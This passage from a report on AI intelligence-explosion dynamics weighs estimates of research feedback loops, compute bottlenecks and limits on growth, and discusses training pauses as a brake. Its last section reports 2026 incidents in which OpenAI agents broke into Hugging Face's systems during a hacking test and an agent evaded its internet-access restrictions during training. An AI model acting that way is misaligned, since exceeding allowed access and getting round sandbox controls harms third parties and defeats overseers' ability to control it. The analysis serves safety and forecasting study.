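The highest estimate leads to the opposite conclusion. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the returns. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, although nobody outside the company knows how small that share was at the start.

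Another way to estimate the missing number suggests a weaker loop. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to inference compute by a measure of how much a more capable AI is worth compared with extra copies of a weaker one. Cunningham and colleagues derive values of 0.15 to 0.3 for this measure from a 2023 study. Even at 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI before each index point was worth 15 per cent. This is a rough check at best, because the study is old and no laboratory publishes the spending share.

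In a note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They regard the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the loop.

### More tasks, done more cheaply

Tadepalli objects to another of the simple model's assumptions, that only the total amount of research labour matters. If that were true, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a brilliant researcher. He points out that, by the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

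He therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do some, and people must do the rest. Better software can increase the share of tasks AI can do, which he calls capability, or the work AI does per unit of inference compute, which he calls efficiency. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

If AI only gets cheaper to run, the tasks that still need people limit progress. For example, if AI can do half the tasks, then under his central assumption about how far one task can make up for another, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output to only about six times what the people could achieve alone. Cheaper AI increases the number of automated researchers, much like population growth. If AI only learns to do more tasks, that number stays fixed, and each task gets less computing power because the same chips have to cover more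 work.

Each condition requires a return greater than 1. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour doubles, on the same chips, when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in effort.

To estimate the efficiency return, Tadepalli divides two growth rates. He takes efficiency to be growing at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, which is about 2.5-fold, and research staff at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold:

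0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Nobody publishes the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, so he infers its growth from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

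Together, these figures imply that better software alone cuts the share of research that only people can do by roughly two-thirds a year. Because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain, the ceiling rises 2.6 times as fast as that share shrinks. Dividing by the growth of research staff gives a capability return of 3.45.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 200,000 times.

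| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49 per cent figure is the share of simulations that produce an explosion when the inputs vary over ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion.

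The more dependable result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. Efficiency's growth rate is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, whereas learning all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth explode, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

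Published estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient differ by more than a factor of ten. Prices of open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions suggest that running AI gets 3.2 times more efficient each year, after allowing for better hardware. In one analysis of training methods, improvements that help small and large models equally account for less than 10 per cent a year. The efficiency return would be 1.36 at the high rate and 0.10 at the low one. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the price data, because it measures the cost of running AI, and splits the rest among three studies of training.

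The capability return is less certain than it looks. The estimate of how much work each doubling automates depends on just 15 test tasks longer than four hours. If the fit starts with one-hour tasks instead, the capability return falls from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

A return of 1.07 would not feel much like an explosion at first. With efficiency as the limiting side, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would make progress at most 1.6 times as fast. Chess research, with its r of 0.83, would have slowed to 56 per cent of its original speed over the same gain. With a return of 3 or 4, by contrast, acceleration could be rapid.

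### Why the two studies lean differently

The two studies cover different stages of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much better models have helped research so far, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli calculates what would happen if recent trends continued until people had very little left to do. Both could be right if the loop is too weak to sustain itself today but grows strong enough later.

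They also cover different effects of better software. In the calculation that gives 0.56, better algorithms make the next model more capable, but each chip still supplies the same amount of AI labour. Cheaper inference adds a second loop, which Cunningham and colleagues describe but don't include in the figure. It could lift the total above 1 even if the first loop is too weak alone. They think it is weak at present, because AI agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model soon ran out of easy improvements.

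Much of the remaining difference comes from estimates of how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues count experimental compute and find that effort triples each year, whereas Tadepalli counts only staff in his central estimate. With a tripling, his efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. He acknowledges that experimental compute may be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion and that his model leaves it out. In his model, AI with better research judgement than any person is also just a cheaper worker, and AI never takes over every task. Those two assumptions could make the model too pessimistic.

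The loop was probably still below the threshold in early 2026. This conclusion depends less on the exact figure of 0.56 than on the fact that even a fourfold gain, a generous estimate, fell short. It could be wrong if algorithmic efficiency is growing much faster than threefold a year, and it is weak evidence about late 2026, when staff were reporting much larger gains.

### What laboratories could publish

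Most of the missing numbers already exist inside AI companies or would be cheap for them to collect.

| Information | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
| Inference compute needed for a fixed level of performance, year by year | Efficiency return |
| Research spending on staff, experimental compute and inference compute | Growth of research effort, and the weight of AI labour in it |
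| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Effect of better models on research |

Spending figures would be especially useful because they are relevant to both studies. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input shows roughly how much 1 per cent more of that input would add to research effort. If the company misjudges this, its spending still shows how much it believes the input would add.

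A randomised experiment would be better evidence than a survey. A laboratory could give some teams a more capable model than others and compare their results, or vary how much labour and experimental compute each team gets. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

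Anthropic has already collected some of the data Tadepalli needs. It sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, but it published only the totals. With the individual ratings, outsiders could check whether long tasks are the last to be automated, as Tadepalli assumes when he uses time horizons.

### What forecasters expect

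In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic forecast a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. A comparison he published with Marina Favaro gives this some support. When Claude and human researchers chose between options in AI research, the 2025 models did better than the people half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues suspect AI may lack this kind of judgement, so the improvement matters more than another gain in coding speed.

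But Clark's forecast concerns autonomy, which doesn't guarantee acceleration. A METR survey from August 2025 addressed acceleration more directly. Experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Both groups answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed.

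Epoch AI gives the sceptics' main argument against software accelerating on its own. Software and hardware have improved at similar rates, which suggests that new chips made many of the software improvements possible. If so, an r estimated from years when computing power grew fast may be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Cunningham take this and several other possible bottlenecks seriously in their note for METR, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

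## What would slow or end a runaway in AI?

Even if AI's feedback loop becomes self-sustaining, it will weaken if research comes to depend on something that doesn't grow with it. The most disputed example is computing power for experiments. However many AI researchers a company runs, they have to test their ideas by training models, and in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays fixed.

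### Can labour replace experiments?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much total research effort grows when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
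| 1 million | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

At σ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers achieve only twice as much.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion requires in each case. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1 and labour has half the weight, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Research by a fixed human staff would then speed up even without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

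One estimate of σ is based on the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. Compute per employee rose about sixfold each time its relative price halved, which gives a σ of about 2.6. This estimate implies that labour can easily replace compute.

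But models also grew over the same years, so if researchers need experiments close in size to the newest model, each useful experiment became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this, they estimate σ at −0.1, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is well supported. Both rest on 27 yearly observations and on the assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, which Whitfill and Wu warn could badly distort the second estimate. Calculating the price of compute another way lowers the first estimate from 2.6 to 0.9, slightly below the threshold.

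Tom Davidson discusses the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. A commenter on the post replied that a low σ, which means that research labour and compute can't easily replace each other, doesn't fit the history of AI. Over 13 years, compute for experiments has varied by a factor of about 100 million and research labour by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If σ were low, the commenter argued, whichever grew more slowly should have nearly halted progress. The commenter also imagined a company with today's staff whose only computer was a man with an abacus. With a low σ, the formula would predict that modern chips could make the company's progress only about four times as fast, which the commenter considered absurd.

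Davidson accepted this argument for raw compute and concluded that σ should be at least about 0.83. With equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour could then multiply research effort by up to 32. If λ, which measures how much extra researchers help, is 0.6, software would improve up to eight times as fast. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If the weights matched that split, software would improve at most about five times as fast.

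Davidson thought the commenter's argument was weaker if the scarce input is frontier-sized experiments, presumably because the number of those experiments has changed much less. Whitfill adds that σ may fall over time, in which case AI progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down once σ dropped below 1.

More efficient experiments would loosen the limit that the supply of chips places on AI research. If researchers can predict how a large model will behave by testing models a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. But this gain happens only once unless AI keeps getting better at such predictions.

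### Improvements that need bigger models

Small tests can miss the most valuable improvements. An earlier study found that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed inventions from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the inventions they tested had reduced the computation only about 8-fold. Published estimates for other inventions raised the total to about 76-fold, still almost 300 times too small to explain the fall.

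Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the models' size. The largest improvement was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. In small models, the switch reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 8 to 29, depending on the performance required. Extrapolating the trend gave a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 models and 352 at the scale of 2023 models. A better balance between model size and training data also helped most in large models. Counted in doublings, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct.

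A laboratory that can't enlarge its training runs would miss such gains, and might not even discover them, because they look unimpressive in small tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort triples every year, the lower rate implies an r of 0.37, far too low for software to accelerate on its own.

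The extrapolation is long, however. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the 2023 figures assume about a million times as much computation as the smallest runs in the fit. The study also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning since 2023.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may instead have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to do large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. An explosion might still be possible, but it would depend on a kind of progress that leading companies have had little reason to pursue.

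Growth in compute could also stop for lack of money. If AI companies spent 1 per cent of the world's output on chips and tripled that spending every year, they would need the world's entire output in just over four years, unless output grew too. Electricity and local opposition could set a limit sooner.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably improve some parts of research long before others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls.

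Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them.

| Efficiency of the process AI improves | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 1 | 0.50% |
| 2 | $75 million | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 | $55 million | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 | $50.5 million | 1.98 | 0.01% |

Even if the first process became free, the second would still cost $50 million, so overall efficiency can at most double. The last column shows one of the elasticities that make up the loop, and the loop's strength falls in proportion to it. A loop that starts with a strength of 1.5 falls to 1 when AI has made the first process twice as efficient, and to 0.27 at ten times. A new spurt could begin if AI learned to improve the second process.

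METR's experiment fits this pattern, as its AI agents soon ran out of ways to speed up the training of a small language model. People's labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, while the agents had almost stopped finding improvements by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The result for the agents comes from a single run, so it shows that such a stall can happen but not how often.

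### Data and tasks that are hard to check

Spurts of progress are most likely where results are easy to check, such as when AI makes a finished model run faster. But to judge a new model design, a laboratory has to train a model with it, so AI may fall behind at design work, which would slow the feedback loop.

A shortage of data could have a similar effect. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Better filtering of web text looks like a one-off gain, but exercises for reinforcement learning are easier to produce in quantity. AI can help design them, so the shortage may ease as AI improves. Other researchers argue that most new algorithms make better use of existing data, in which case data need not become a bottleneck.

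Some skills are hard to learn from any existing data. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions knowledge that is hard to put into words and knowledge that depends on context. An AI company might have to collect such data by putting its models to work in hospitals or factories, and the data would arrive only as fast as the work there gets done. Progress on easily checked tasks could still spread to these skills. For example, an AI system working only to raise test scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help it with everything else.

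### How short can a round get?

Every improvement takes some minimum time to produce and put to use. Ord's examples range from decades to seconds. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades. Improving the main training of a model takes months. Changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of the system, so Ord expects the loop of scaffold improvements to run out quickly if the model doesn't change.

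When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train the same model in half the time, but it gives up the better model it could have trained in the full time. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, count training time and limited compute as the two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. They think both would slow the explosion, but that laboratories could plausibly find ways around them.

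If rounds have a minimum length, the Zeno condition fails and growth can't reach infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks an explosion might instead go through four phases.

| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential, at a human pace |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter | Super-exponential |
| 2 | Rounds are as short as they can get | Exponential, at a much faster pace |
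| 3 | AI approaches a ceiling | Levelling off |

In Solomonoff's example with a minimum round of one month, phase 1 ends after almost four years, when computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. If the ceiling is a million times the starting speed and nothing slows growth on the way, phase 2 lasts only 15 months.

Growth in phase 2 stays steady only if every round multiplies efficiency by the same factor. If ideas get harder to find and nothing makes up for it, growth slows in this phase too.

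The ceiling may also be far below the highest possible intelligence. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may be much worse than the best computer physics allows, and the best possible neural network much worse than some other design. An explosion could stall even earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started it.

### How much could change first?

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how far better software could take AI once AI research is fully automated. The model keeps compute fixed and assumes that AI labour grows in proportion to the level of software. The outcome depends on how much automation initially speeds up software progress, on r, on how much parallel work is duplicated, and on how far software is from its limits.

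Forethought's summary gives about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than a year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten. A year of progress here combines a year's growth in compute with a year's improvement in software, both at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its usual gains to deliver three years of progress, and twenty years' worth to deliver ten. If software efficiency usually triples every year, it would have to rise about 730-fold to deliver three years of progress and about 3.5 billion-fold to deliver ten.

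Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in a forum version of the paper, guesses at what a million-fold gain would mean. A company that started with 30,000 AI researchers, each as capable as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, might end up with 30 million. These would think 120 times as fast as a person and be far more capable than any human expert.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. Their estimate of how far software can improve before reaching its limits is especially speculative, because it is based on people's guesses. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of the two researchers agreed that the range for this estimate should be much wider, which would make very large explosions more likely.

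Progress can be very fast without a runaway. Even Ord's steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. With Davidson's value of σ and equal weights, progress could be up to eight times as fast, even though labour could not fully replace compute. A bottleneck can therefore prevent an explosion and still leave people very little time to adapt.

### Pauses as a brake

People can also slow the loop deliberately. This is negative feedback if faster or more dangerous progress leads to stronger restraint, as it did when Fermi's operators pushed the cadmium strip back in when the power rose. Ord suggests several such measures, including limits on how much AI's capabilities may increase in a month and compulsory pauses when those capabilities reach certain levels.

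In 2026, two companies paused some of their training after their models had caused trouble. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

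OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round the restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any work in which those models used tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Anthropic later moved the main training of its next model from November to January.

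Delaying a training run slows the loop less than it might seem, because other research continues. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run delayed by six weeks starts with algorithms about 14 per cent more efficient. OpenAI's ban on tool use should have slowed the loop more while it lasted, because it also removed the AI labour that helps with research.

A company that pauses alone also doesn't stop its competitors, and it can later catch up partly by learning from them. Local opposition to data centres affects the whole industry. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to at least 20 American projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. But it takes effect slowly, by limiting the supply of compute, and isn't a response to what any particular model does.

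A brake also has to work faster than the loop it controls. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found out on 20 July, a week after it ended, that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's report on the incident. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they get about 2 per cent more efficient during a week's delay. At ten times that pace, they would get about 24 per cent more efficient before anyone knew there was a reason to stop.
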